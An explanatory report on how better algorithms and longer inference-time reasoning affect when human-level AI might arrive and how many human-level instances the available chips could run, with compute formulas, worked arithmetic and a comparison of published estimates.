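# How algorithmic efficiency and inference compute affect AI timelines and the number of human-level AI systems

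## Training compute, inference compute and the two questions

Human-level AI means artificial intelligence that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Forecasts of its arrival have often relied on a single quantity, the amount of computation ("compute") that developers use to train a model. Training compute has become a poorer guide for two reasons. Algorithms improve, so the same amount of training compute yields a better model than it did a year earlier. Developers have also learned to get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from larger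 models alone.

Either development could bring human-level AI forward, but they may have opposite effects on how many human-level systems the available hardware can run once the first one exists.

### Counting the computation

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. The model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let P be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Computation is measured in FLOP, and hardware speed in FLOP per second. These quantities vary so widely that people in the field count in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of 100, and half an OOM is a factor of about three.

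Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived two approximations that researchers still use. To produce one token, the model passes its input once through all its layers, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2P FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, and which costs about twice as much as the forward pass. Each training token therefore costs about 6P FLOP, and the whole run costs that much D times over:

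- Training compute ≈ 6PD
- Inference compute per token ≈ 2P

"Inference" means running a model after training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and each token the model writes takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the training run uses as much compute as writing six billion answers of 1,000 tokens each (own arithmetic). The number of training tokens, D, appears only in the first formula, so doubling the training data doubles the training compute without changing the compute per written token, while doubling the parameters doubles both.

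Both formulas are rough, and the second becomes less accurate as the text gets longer, which matters for reasoning. To produce each token, a model also processes the preceding text through a mechanism called attention, which takes more compute as the text grows. Kaplan and colleagues left this term out because their models mostly handled passages of 1,024 tokens. By their formula for attention, if a model represents each token by a list of 10,000 numbers, attention over 1,000 tokens of earlier text adds less than 1% to the compute needed for the next token, but attention over 100,000 tokens adds 83% (own arithmetic, for a model of that early design). *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research on scaling laws, keeps the same factor of 6 but includes the length of the text in its compute count.

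A FLOP count also does not exactly measure chip time. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, treats the simplest case, a model on a single chip, and takes the time per token to be the longer of the time to read all the parameters from memory and the time to do the arithmetic. One reading of the parameters can serve many users' requests at once, so a chip with few requests spends most of its time reading from memory. As requests accumulate, the chip time per token falls until the arithmetic becomes the limit. The figure of 2P is therefore best read as a lower bound on chip time per token, which a service can approach only when it has many requests to process at once.

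Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which a small routing component sends each token through only a few of the model's parts. For these models, P in both formulas means the active parameters, those that a given token passes through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active. Processing a token at inference therefore takes about 26 billion FLOP, not 94 billion (own arithmetic), though the hardware must still hold all 47 billion parameters in memory. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) likewise applies the factor of 6 to active parameters only.

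### How a model comes to reason

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no particular tendency to give useful responses.

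Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks, and the training procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so the reward doesn't require human judgement. Training compute includes this stage, but 6PD approximates it less well than pre-training because the model must also generate the attempts it learns from.

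A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A reasoning model has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought that improve its answers. Each token of reasoning takes about as much compute as a token of the answer, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer uses about 100 times the compute of the same model answering immediately (own arithmetic).

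*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to spend extra inference compute on a problem. In sequential reasoning, later computation builds on earlier computation, as in one long chain of thought. In parallel sampling, the model makes many separate attempts, and some procedure then selects an answer, for instance the most common one.

Their own experiment is a simple example of the sequential kind. They trained a model of 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked problems. Then, whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, they suppressed the stop signal and added the word "Wait" to its reasoning. In one case the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after the "Wait" it rechecked the word and found the third. On a mathematics competition of 30 problems, adding "Wait" raised the score from 50% to 57%, after which adding it more times stopped helping. That is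 a gain of two problems, so the result is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of how much it helps.

Parallel sampling has a different weakness. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, it needs about a thousand tries to produce one good answer, plus some way to pick that answer out from the bad ones. As a result, according to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), each further problem often takes exponentially more compute once the easy ones run out.

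The two methods also differ in how long they take and how much compute they use. Separate attempts can run in parallel on different chips, so a thousand can take no longer than one. A chain of thought has to run in order, since each token depends on the ones before it. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) points out that the chain also uses more compute for the same number of tokens, because attention has to cover an ever longer text. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that sequential reasoning has nonetheless become the dominant method, but found that it is not yet effective for tasks that depend heavily on knowledge.

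### When, and how many

We can use these quantities to ask two questions about human-level AI: when will it arrive, and how many human-level instances can run at that point?

An instance is the amount of running AI that does the work of one human professional in the same time. Because it measures work, the number of instances can differ from the number of copies. A copy that works as well as a person but ten times as fast counts as ten instances. If ten copies must work together to match one person, they count as one instance.

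The hardware links the two questions. The philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the chips used to train a model can run it afterwards, so a developer that has just finished a large training run already has enough hardware to run many copies. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of millions. The number of human-level instances this provides depends on how much compute each one needs to do a professional's work.

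Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, an economic model of the transition to advanced AI, explicitly separates the two questions. It combines the date when someone first trains a human-level system, the FLOP per second needed to run such a system, and the FLOP per second available each year. From these it can calculate the first year in which any given number of such systems could run. Davidson suggests, as an endpoint for the transition, the year in which 10 billion systems could run, which he takes as a sign that the collective cognitive abilities of AI well exceed those of humanity.

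The number of AI systems matters even when AI can already do the work. Davidson asks the reader to imagine AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks at a time when the world has only enough compute to run one such system. Almost nobody would lose a job to it. To take over a task completely, AI must do more of it than all the people now doing it combined.

A few thousand human-level instances, each costing more than a professional's salary, would resemble the staff of one large research organisation. Their owner would presumably set them to the most valuable problems available, quite possibly AI research, and most of the economy would carry on much as before. A few hundred million cheap instances would outnumber the full-time workers in the United States, of whom there were about 135 million in 2024, and could work through the night. In Davidson's growth model, even an infinite supply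 of cognitive labour raises economic output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of buildings and machines stay fixed. But technology would probably improve with so many new researchers working on it.

Davidson mostly set aside the price of running AI. He estimated that renting enough compute to match a human brain already cost only about $10 an hour, so he expected AI to undercut human workers as soon as it could do their tasks. In a footnote, he allows that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive to run and become cheaper with time. Reasoning models have made that possibility considerably more plausible.

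The question "how many?" also needs a date. The number at arrival is how many human-level instances can run when human-level AI first exists. The number at a fixed date is how many can run in a given calendar year, whenever the first one arrived. The two can come apart, as an example with invented figures shows:

- Without longer reasoning, human-level AI arrives in 2032, and 1,000,000 instances can run that year.
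- With longer reasoning, it arrives in 2028 with 10,000 instances, and the number grows tenfold every two years, reaching 1,000,000 in 2032.

Longer reasoning has cut the number of human-level systems at arrival by two OOMs, but it has left the number in 2032 unchanged and raised the number in the four years before that from zero. Reasoning models therefore mean fewer systems at arrival, but not fewer at a fixed date. This result depends on the rate of growth. If the number only tripled every two years, it would reach 90,000 in 2032, well short of the million. Even then, a developer could train the model that would have arrived in 2032 anyway and run that one instead, provided that the hardware and research of the first case were still available. A lower number at a fixed date therefore requires more than a costly early system. For example, the early system would have to draw money or chips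 away from the work that makes later ones cheap.

An early arrival can also reduce the number of human-level systems at arrival, regardless of how much reasoning each system does. Lukas Finnveden's essay *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* observes that if human-level AI comes out of a smaller training run, fewer copies will fit on the cluster of chips that trained it. But a small run also uses only a small share of the world's chips, which leaves more to buy or rent. The number of copies that fit on the training cluster at first may therefore be a poor guide to the number running a year later.

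Better algorithms and longer reasoning can both reduce the training compute needed for human-level AI, but they have opposite effects on how many instances the same chips can run. When a better algorithm lets a smaller model reach the same level, training compute (6PD) and inference compute per token (2P) both fall, so each instance needs less hardware. Longer reasoning lets a small model match a much larger one on problems that it already solves some of the time, as *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) notes, but the small model then uses more compute on every problem, so the same chips support fewer instances. Ord concludes that the first human-level systems may be fewer and more expensive than the older pattern of scaling implied. However, both kinds of progress are happening at once, and better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for long reasoning.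 The net effect depends on how much extra reasoning the first human-level system needs and how quickly developers can then reduce that amount.

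## What counts as one human-level instance, and how many the training hardware could run

The number of human-level instances that a set of chips can run is the compute the chips supply each second divided by the compute one instance uses each second. A developer that has just trained a model can estimate the chips' supply quite well. The compute used by one instance is much harder to estimate, because forecasters have had to guess at a system that nobody had yet built. They therefore rely on anchors, which are features of human work that stand in for the system's unknown compute use. The usual anchors are the speed at which people handle words, the computation in a human brain, and the price of an hour's work.

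### Counting in words

The simplest anchor is the number of tokens per second that would match a person. Multiplying that rate by the compute per token gives the compute for one instance:

- Compute per instance ≈ tokens per second × 2P

Published rates run from about 1 to 13 tokens per second. The lowest is for typing, which averages 52 words a minute, or 1.2 tokens per second. *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay forecasting human-level AI by 2027, puts a person's inner monologue at about 100 tokens a minute, or 1.7 per second. People read about 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens per second. The highest rate comes from the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on How Quickly AI Could Automate the Economy* (2023), in which Davidson assumes each copy of a model produces 10 words per second, or 13.3 tokens, and remarks that this is a bit faster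 than a human can think. In writing he has used 10 tokens per second.

None of these rates measures thinking. Typing at 52 words a minute for eight hours would produce about 25,000 words (own arithmetic), which hardly anyone writes in a day, so typing speed overstates what professionals write. But a mathematician who writes nothing for an hour may have thought a great deal, and a reasoning model would have to write out much of that thinking. The highest rate is only about 11 times the lowest, which is a small spread by the standards of this subject. A more serious worry is that all four rates assume a token from the machine is worth as much as a token of human thought.

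### Brains and wages

The second anchor is the computing power needed to match the human brain, which doesn't depend on counting words. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. Such software might be very hard to create, he added, so his figure describes what could suffice in principle. An actual language model may need much more or much less. A model with one trillion parameters writing ten tokens per second uses 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, a fiftieth of Carlsmith's figure. At the same speed, a model would need 50 trillion parameters to reach his figure (own arithmetic).

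Wages are a different sort of anchor because they determine how many instances somebody would pay for, not how many the chips can run. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and a professional costs $50 an hour, both invented figures. At ten tokens per second, taken here as the person's rate, the model writes 36,000 tokens in an hour, for 36 cents. It could use about 140 times as many tokens as the person for the same cost (own arithmetic). At these prices, a system could be competitive with people well before it could do the same work with as few tokens.

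A person works about eight hours a day and a chip can run for 24, so some estimates multiply their result by three. The figures below leave out this adjustment and compare an instance with a professional during working hours.

### Fast, laborious and uneven systems

The definition of an instance as an amount of work settles some awkward cases and not others.

A copy that works ten times as fast as a person counts as ten instances, but it also writes ten times as many tokens each second. The chips can therefore run only a tenth as many such copies, and the number of instances stays the same. An estimate that counts copies at a human pace and then multiplies by ten for speed counts the same tokens twice, unless the hardware can supply the extra tokens. Writing tokens faster may also not mean finishing work faster, because some work involves waiting, for example for a chemical reaction. Amodei,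 in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), expects powerful AI to act at 10 to 100 times human speed, but says that the response time of the physical world, or of the software it uses, may limit it.

Another system might match a professional but need 1,000 times as many tokens, perhaps because it makes mistakes it must later correct or explores many approaches a person would dismiss at a glance. If the person's work corresponds to ten tokens per second, one instance needs 10,000 tokens per second to keep pace, and chips that could have run a million instances at the lower rate can run only 1,000.

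The division also leaves out how long each job takes. Suppose a single copy of this system writes 50 tokens per second and has to reason in sequence. It then takes 200 times as long as the person to finish a job, however many chips its owner has. Two hundred copies working on separate jobs would together match the person's rate, so they count as one instance, but each job would still take 200 times as long (own arithmetic). A company with a steady supply of independent tasks may tolerate that delay, but the 200 copies can't replace the professional for someone who needs a single answer within days.

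Human-level instances are hardest to count when a model's ability is uneven. Suppose that a model needs a tenth of the tokens a person would on half of a job, and ten times as many on the other half. It needs about five times the person's tokens for the whole job, so it is a fifth as productive. The correct average is over tokens needed, and it depends mostly on the harder tasks because they use most of the tokens. Averaging the model's ability per token (10 on one half, 0.1 on the other) would wrongly make it five times as productive. If the owner gives the model only the easy half, the same chips do the work of 50 times as many people as they would on the whole job (own arithmetic). The number of instances therefore depends on the work they do, and a single figure has to assume some mixture of tasks.

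If the model cannot do one part of the job at all, generating more tokens will not help. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Davidson defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any cognitive task a human professional can do, at least as well. He then notes that, under this definition, a few tasks nobody had bothered to automate would disqualify a system that had otherwise transformed the economy. Requiring "nearly all" cognitive work avoids this problem but leaves it somewhat unclear which tasks may be missing.

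### From a training run to tokens per second

The older expectation that the training hardware could run a very large number of instances follows from the two compute formulas, 6PD for training and 2P per token for inference. Suppose a cluster trains a model in t seconds.

1. The training run takes 6PD FLOP in all, so the cluster supplies 6PD/t FLOP per second.
2. After training, each token that the model writes takes 2P FLOP.
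3. Dividing the first by the second, the cluster can write (6PD/t) ÷ 2P = 3D/t tokens per second.

The number of parameters cancels out. During training, the cluster processed D/t tokens per second, and each took three times as much compute as generating a token does, so the same cluster can generate 3D/t tokens per second. A cluster that can train on much of the internet in a few months can therefore generate text very quickly.

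For a model with one trillion parameters (P = 10¹²) and 20 trillion training tokens (D = 2 × 10¹³), trained in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the numbers are:

- Training compute: 6PD = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- Speed of the cluster: 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- Tokens written afterwards: 3D/t ≈ 6.9 million per second
- Instances at 10 tokens per second: about 690,000

The cluster could run about 520,000 instances at 13.3 tokens per second each, or about 6 million at typing speed. If each instance needs 1,000 times as many tokens as a person, the original estimate of 690,000 instances falls to about 690. These figures are my own calculations.

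Under the "Chinchilla" rule, named after a model DeepMind trained in 2022, a developer gets the best model for a given amount of training compute by using about 20 training tokens per parameter, so P and D grow together. A run with 100 times the compute has ten times the parameters and ten times the data. If t is unchanged, 3D/t also rises tenfold, so the cluster can generate ten times as many tokens per second. The number of copies the training cluster can run therefore grows with the square root of training compute, which means that the more compute it takes to train human-level AI, the more copies the cluster could run once training ends.

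### What the derivation assumes

The formula 3D/t assumes that the cluster performs as many FLOP per second in inference as in training. A chip may reach a smaller share of its theoretical speed when it generates text, because it has to wait for memory. If the cluster achieved 40% of its theoretical speed in training and 10% in generating text, the 690,000 instances would fall to about 170,000 (own arithmetic). The formula also leaves out attention over long texts, as does the figure of 2P.

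The number of copies also depends on the length of the training run. For a given amount of training compute, a 200-day run needs half as many chips as a 100-day run, so half as many copies fit on the cluster afterwards. According to the research institute Epoch AI, GPT-3 trained for 35 days and GPT-4 for about 95, and no frontier run at the time of its review had lasted longer than 180 days. Longer runs risk finishing with obsolete hardware and methods, so the error from run length is probably no more than a factor of two or three.

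Reinforcement learning changes the formula slightly. If C is the total training compute, including reinforcement learning, the cluster can generate C/(2Pt) tokens per second. Using more compute to train a model of the same size in the same time therefore requires a larger cluster, which can run more copies. The derivation also assumes that the developer uses the whole cluster, and no other chips, to run the model. A developer may want to keep some of the cluster for training its next model, or may rent far more hardware elsewhere.

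### The published estimates

Davidson worked through this calculation for GPT-4. He assumed that GPT-4 used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which implies a cluster supplying 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. By the Chinchilla rule, such a run trains a model of about 500 billion parameters, which uses 10¹² FLOP per token. The cluster could then generate 3 million tokens per second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens per second each. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he extends this to 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6 by supposing that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data of the last. He made these extrapolations in 2023, and they don't describe the models OpenAI later released under those names. The copies are also not human-level instances. Davidson's point was that once such a run produced a system as good as an expert AI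 researcher, its developer could immediately run millions of copies of it.

Finnveden's estimate starts from the world's chips instead of one company's. When he wrote, the world's graphics processors and similar AI chips could supply about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, and he assumed that at least a quarter of this would go to running human-level AI if it existed. At half their theoretical speed, those chips could train a Chinchilla-style model of about 11 trillion parameters in a year, then run it at about 23 million tokens per second. At ten tokens per second per instance, that is 2.3 million instances (own arithmetic). Finnveden calls this a rough lower bound because a smaller model would run faster on the same chips, and the world could not train a larger one.

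He uses the term "token-equivalents" because a model might learn from units longer than single tokens. If each training example were an hour-long task, training a model of the same size would take far more compute and a correspondingly larger cluster. For a model of 100 trillion parameters trained in three months, he calculates that the training cluster could run about a trillion token-equivalents per second.

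Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) gives a higher number. It argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overwhelm humanity by their numbers. Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, assumed that the first human-level system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The training compute could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years) or, as he puts it, several hundred million copies for a year each. That would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

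This is a total amount of work, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the cluster could run about 300 million. If the developer did the same training in 100 days, it would need a larger cluster, which could run over a billion (own arithmetic). Karnofsky's result is also sensitive to his choice of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At ten tokens per second, that corresponds to a model with five trillion parameters. Using 10³⁰ FLOP to train it would require nearly 7,000 tokens per parameter, over 300 times the Chinchilla figure. A Chinchilla-style model trained for a year with the same compute would be much larger, and the cluster could run only about 17 million instances of it (own arithmetic).

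Aschenbrenner expected many millions of instances, perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", running at more than ten times human speed soon after. He counted all the chips that would be serving AI by then, and assumed that the best model would cost about as much per token as it did in 2024. His evidence was that GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release, though it was far more capable. He also argued that the cost per token could stay flat as models grow. If effective compute grows 10,000-fold, with a factor of 100 from more hardware and another 100 from better algorithms, the Chinchilla rule implies a model 100 times larger. The algorithmic gains would offset the added cost of running that model if they reduce inference compute as much as training compute. Aschenbrenner admits that gains in training efficiency do not always carry over to inference, and he relies partly on other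 savings that affect inference alone.

Amodei writes, without giving such a calculation, that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of instances of it, which matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, and that each instance would work at 10 to 100 times human speed. He first published these figures in 2024, when he based the speed on models that could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. Larger models had slowed this and better chips had sped it up, and the two effects had roughly cancelled. If the speed carried over to finished work, millions of copies would amount to at least tens of millions of human-level instances (own arithmetic). Amodei is also describing a system above human level, one smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

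In the same essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses. He introduces the number with "say", as an illustration for a discussion of national security, and does not derive it from a count of chips, although Fortune (2026) reported it alongside the forecast for 2027.

An example in Davidson's report on takeoff speeds is at the high extreme. If AGI took 10³⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to run, and a tenth of the compute available in that year went to running it, the world could run about 3 trillion copies. The number is this large, even though each copy would use ten times as much compute as Carlsmith attributes to the brain, because a world able to train such a demanding system would have so much hardware. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated a much lower number than most of these authors.

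### Why the estimates differ so much

Participants in BlueDot Impact's course on AI safety tried five methods of estimating the number of human-level instances at arrival. Using Epoch AI's model, they projected that the largest training run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 9,000 times as much as GPT-4's. If the run lasts 100 days, the cluster must supply about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP per second. Three of the methods divide this supply, directly or in effect, by different amounts of compute per instance. The table compares them at Davidson's rate of 10 words per second and adds the result of the 3D/t formula.

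| Assumption | Compute per instance (FLOP per second) | Instances in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per token stays in the same proportion to training compute as for GPT-3 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 7,800 |
| Parameters and data grow together, by the 3D/t formula (own arithmetic) | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 21 million |
| An instance uses as much compute as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain | 10¹⁵ | 22 million |
| Cost per token stays where it was for GPT-4 | 3.6 × 10¹² (own arithmetic) | 6.1 billion |

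The highest result is almost 800,000 times the lowest, on practically the same hardware. The entire difference comes from assumptions about what one instance uses.

The lowest figure deserves little weight, and the participants called its method their least appealing. The ratio of training compute to compute per token is 6PD ÷ 2P, or 3D, so holding it at GPT-3's level means holding the training data at GPT-3's 300 billion tokens (own arithmetic). The model of 2030 would have to be enormous to use up its training compute on so little text, and it would be very expensive to run. When the participants applied the ratio method to GPT-4, they got 52,000 copies if each token passes through all of the 1.76 trillion parameters that outsiders believe the model has, and 518,000 if it passes through a tenth of them. Confusing total with active parameters can therefore throw an estimate off by an order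 of magnitude.

The highest figure depends on the strong assumption that algorithms will improve enough to keep the compute per token flat as models grow. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run 9,000 times as large produces a model about 95 times as large, so by 2030 these improvements must cut the compute per token for a model of a given size by a factor of about 95 (own arithmetic). The method also starts from an estimate that GPT-4 produced about 9 million tokens per second, which comes from multiplying guesses about ChatGPT's users, their queries and the length of the replies. That estimate reflects demand as well as hardware capacity.

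The close agreement between the two middle figures is partly luck. A Chinchilla-style model from this run would have about 40 trillion parameters, and writing 10 words per second with it would take almost exactly the 10¹⁵ FLOP per second that Carlsmith attributes to the brain (own arithmetic). At a different date the two figures would diverge. The participants' fourth method, which counts chips, also gives 20 million. It starts from a projected 102 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 in 2030 and an estimate that one H100 can produce 256 tokens per second with GPT-4, then divides by 100 to account for a larger model. Since the factor of 100 comes from the Chinchilla rule, this method isn't fully independent of the 3D/t formula either. With chips that make better use of their memory, it gives 65 million.

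These results all assume that the machine needs no more tokens than the person. The fifth method drops that assumption and divides the other methods' results by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Dividing by 1,000 reduces the brain and chip methods from around 20 million instances to around 20,000, and even the flat-cost method falls to 6 million. The participants had no data for choosing among these divisors. Applying one to the brain method is also questionable, because Carlsmith's figure is supposed to cover everything a brain needs for its work, however many words that takes. The participants concluded that the number at arrival is probably between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions, with most methods giving results towards the higher end.

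They also averaged their results, which gave 2.8 billion, or 61 million after they removed the ten highest and the ten lowest. Neither average means much, because the figures come from different years between 2025 and the mid-2030s and from assumptions that contradict one another. For most methods, growth in hardware alone raises the number several hundredfold or more over that period. Dates also explain much of the disagreement among the other authors. Davidson's 300,000 refers to a cluster that existed in 2022, and Karnofsky's several hundred million refers to one in 2036. To use such an estimate, a reader needs to pick a year, then a model size, and then work out how many tokens the system needs to do a day's work. The published estimates are most useful for the year and model size, and provide almost no information about the number of tokens.

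### Many mediocre systems before a few brilliant ones

Finnveden concluded from his lower bound that when AI first contributes as much to research as people do, the average token must be worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. If the world can afford to train a model, it can run that model at 23 million tokens per second or more, and there are perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of AI researchers. If each token were worth a second of a researcher's thought, AI would be doing much more research than people, so the point of equal contribution would already have passed. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact value of the bound, because the bound is so far above the number of researchers.

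With 10,000 researchers, for instance, there would be 2,300 tokens for every second that a researcher works, so the AI systems could match the whole field even if each token were worth only 1/2,300 of a researcher-second (own arithmetic). Their collective ability would come from thinking at great length, splitting problems into small parts, or generating many possible solutions and choosing among them. Finnveden therefore expects AI to change the world first through a great deal of mediocre or specialised thinking, and only later by being broadly better than human experts. He notes that a user might not see any of this and might take the system for a single very clever AI.

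Long chains of thought fit this picture reasonably well. One could object that a reasoning model that solves a harder problem by thinking longer has produced better thinking, not just more of it. Finnveden replies that a long series of modest steps still counts as plenty of mediocre thinking if it adds up to something as useful as better thinking would have been. He acknowledges that the argument is less secure in assuming that models will keep needing huge amounts of training data. If a new method let them learn from far less, D would fall, and so would 3D/t.

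The inference also depends on the premise, which Finnveden states in a footnote, that numbers or speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. This is plausible where a computer can check the answers, because a thousand poor attempts then use up little besides compute. It is much less plausible where recognising a good idea is as hard as having one. He also mentions that AI might take over tasks one by one as it becomes good enough at each, in which case the uses where it remains worse than people might never matter very much.

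The number of human-level instances when such AI first arrives depends greatly on whether quantity can substitute for quality. If it can, AI would match the 10,000 researchers while it was still inefficient, and the chips that could run 2.3 million instances at ten tokens per second would then do the work of 10,000 people. If it can't, AI would contribute little to research until individual systems were good enough, and Finnveden would then expect them to overtake people by a huge margin. There would be about two million instances as soon as one system was as good as a human researcher.

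## Algorithmic efficiency: what it saves and how fast it improves

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train human-level AI, so a smaller cluster can finish training in a given time. Whether that smaller cluster then runs fewer instances depends on how much the algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run each instance.

Training efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level of performance. Inference efficiency is how little compute the trained model needs to perform at that level. One can improve without the other. For instance, a change to attention that reduces the memory a model needs to generate text makes the model cheaper to run but may not reduce the compute needed to pre-train it.

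Researchers usually express an improvement's value as its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same benefit. If a new method reaches the same performance as the old one with half the compute, its gain is 2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a gain of about 7 (95% confidence interval 3 to 46).

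Effective compute is a developer's physical training compute multiplied by all the gains in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. A developer who trains with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of 2023, has 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute in 2023 terms. Forecasters find this useful because it puts hardware and algorithms on one scale. Suppose human-level AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms don't improve, reaching that level takes five years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, it takes 2.8 years (own arithmetic).

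### Saving data and saving parameters

The cluster in the earlier example trains a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days and can then run about 690,000 instances at ten tokens per second each. If researchers find a way to reach the same performance with a tenth of the training data, training compute (6PD) falls tenfold, so a cluster a tenth the size can finish the run in the same 100 days. But the model still has a trillion parameters, so generating each token takes as much compute as before. The smaller cluster can run only about 69,000 instances, while the original can still run 690,000.

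Now suppose the new method needs a tenth of the parameters and the same amount of data. Training compute again falls tenfold, and this time the compute per written token does too. The smaller cluster can run the full 690,000 instances, and the original cluster can run 6.9 million.

| Advance | Instances on the smallest sufficient cluster | Instances on the original cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 690,000 | 690,000 |
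| A tenth of the data | 69,000 | 690,000 |
| A tenth of the parameters | 690,000 | 6.9 million |

(All figures are this report's own arithmetic.) The two advances, one saving parameters and the other saving data, save the same amount of training compute, so they bring human-level AI forward equally. Only the saving in parameters raises the number of instances that can run on the same hardware. Saving data mainly brings the date forward, and if the developer owns only as many chips as the training run required, it also lowers the number of instances that can run when human-level AI arrives. An advance that improves only inference efficiency mainly raises the number of instances.

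A developer can trade one saving for the other by training a smaller model on more data. In the usual scaling law, one part of a model's error shrinks as parameters grow and another shrinks as data grows. If each part is inversely proportional to the 0.3 power of its quantity, a round value close to published ones, a model with a quarter of the parameters needs about 11 times the data to do equally well. After the tenfold saving in data, the developer could train this smaller model on about 22 trillion tokens with 28% of the original training compute, and the original cluster could run 2.8 million instances of it. Under the same assumption, a model less than a tenth of the original size could not reach the same level with any amount of data (own arithmetic).

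Developers do make this exchange. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), write that frontier models train on up to 100 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends, to reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning and for serving users. Developers can therefore use part of an advance in data efficiency to make a model smaller, and the table shows only the two extremes.

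The statistical model of Ho and colleagues (2024) treats better algorithms as multiplying a language model's parameters and training data by separate factors that grow each year. It attributes 17% of the improvement between a 2012 language model and GPT-3 to more efficient use of data, only 2% to more efficient use of parameters, and the rest to larger models and datasets. If this split is right, past algorithmic progress has mostly brought forward the date of human-level AI rather than increased the number of systems that could be run. But Anson Ho, the lead author, calls the split weak evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a guide he published in February 2026. The confidence intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes made parameter efficiency the larger share. The estimate for overall compute was much more stable, but it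 is more useful for predicting the date than the number of systems.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. It distinguishes two meanings of "algorithmic progress". Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better algorithms to capabilities that no model has had before.

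Catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe from models' release dates, test scores and training compute. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure, because comparing today's methods with those of 2012 requires knowing how a 2012 method would perform with today's compute. Nobody ran that experiment in 2012, so researchers train small models with the old method, measure how performance improves with compute, and extrapolate.

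The two rates can differ because followers have advantages that make catching up faster. Once a model has reached some level, other developers can train on its outputs. They also know that the level can be reached, and often roughly how the leader reached it. However, if extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a good algorithm there may replace an enormous amount of compute, which would raise the frontier rate. Scher doubts that we know how sharply returns diminish on practical tasks.

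The date of human-level AI depends on progress at the frontier, since there is no human-level model yet to catch up with. Once one exists, catch-up progress affects how many human-level systems can run, because a later model that reaches the same level with less training compute is often smaller, so more instances fit on the same chips.

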